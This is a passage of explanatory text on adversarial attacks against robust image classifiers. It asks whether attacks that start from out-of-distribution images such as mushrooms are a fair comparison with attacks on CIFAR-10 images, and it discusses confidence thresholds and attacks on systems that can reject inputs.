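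### Is the comparison fair?

A network trained on CIFAR-10 has learned to recognise the correct class of a familiar image, so a targeted attack has to overcome the evidence for that class before it can establish a new one. A mushroom belongs to none of the CIFAR-10 classes, so an attack that starts from a mushroom image has no such evidence to overcome. Part of the gap may therefore come from the attacker's task being easier, and does not necessarily mean that the defence works less well near mushroom images.

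Sehwag and colleagues removed one source of unfairness by never targeting the class that the network already predicts, so every successful attack has to change the answer. But a weak guess is still easier to change than a well-supported answer. A tester could control for this by matching each OOD image with a CIFAR-10 image on which the network is equally unsure. If the gap in attack success disappeared, low margins would explain it. If it remained, the network's outputs must also change faster around OOD images as the input changes. No study appears to have done this.

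Attacks are easier when they start from an OOD image, and this is a problem for anyone who relies on the system, because the attacker chooses the starting image and a confident wrong label does harm whether or not the image had a correct one. This concern is strongest where the label is confident. Successful attacks from OOD photographs had a mean confidence of 0.97 to 0.99 on the two robust MNIST networks and about 0.8 on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. On the certified CIFAR-10 network it was only about 0.36, so a simple confidence threshold might reject many of those images.

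The objection is much weaker when a system can reject inputs, because rejection is then the correct answer for an OOD image. *HALO* defines an attack on such a system as a perturbation that moves an OOD image across the detector's threshold from rejected to accepted, or a familiar image from accepted to rejected. Both attacks turn a correct decision into a wrong one, so a tester can compare them directly.
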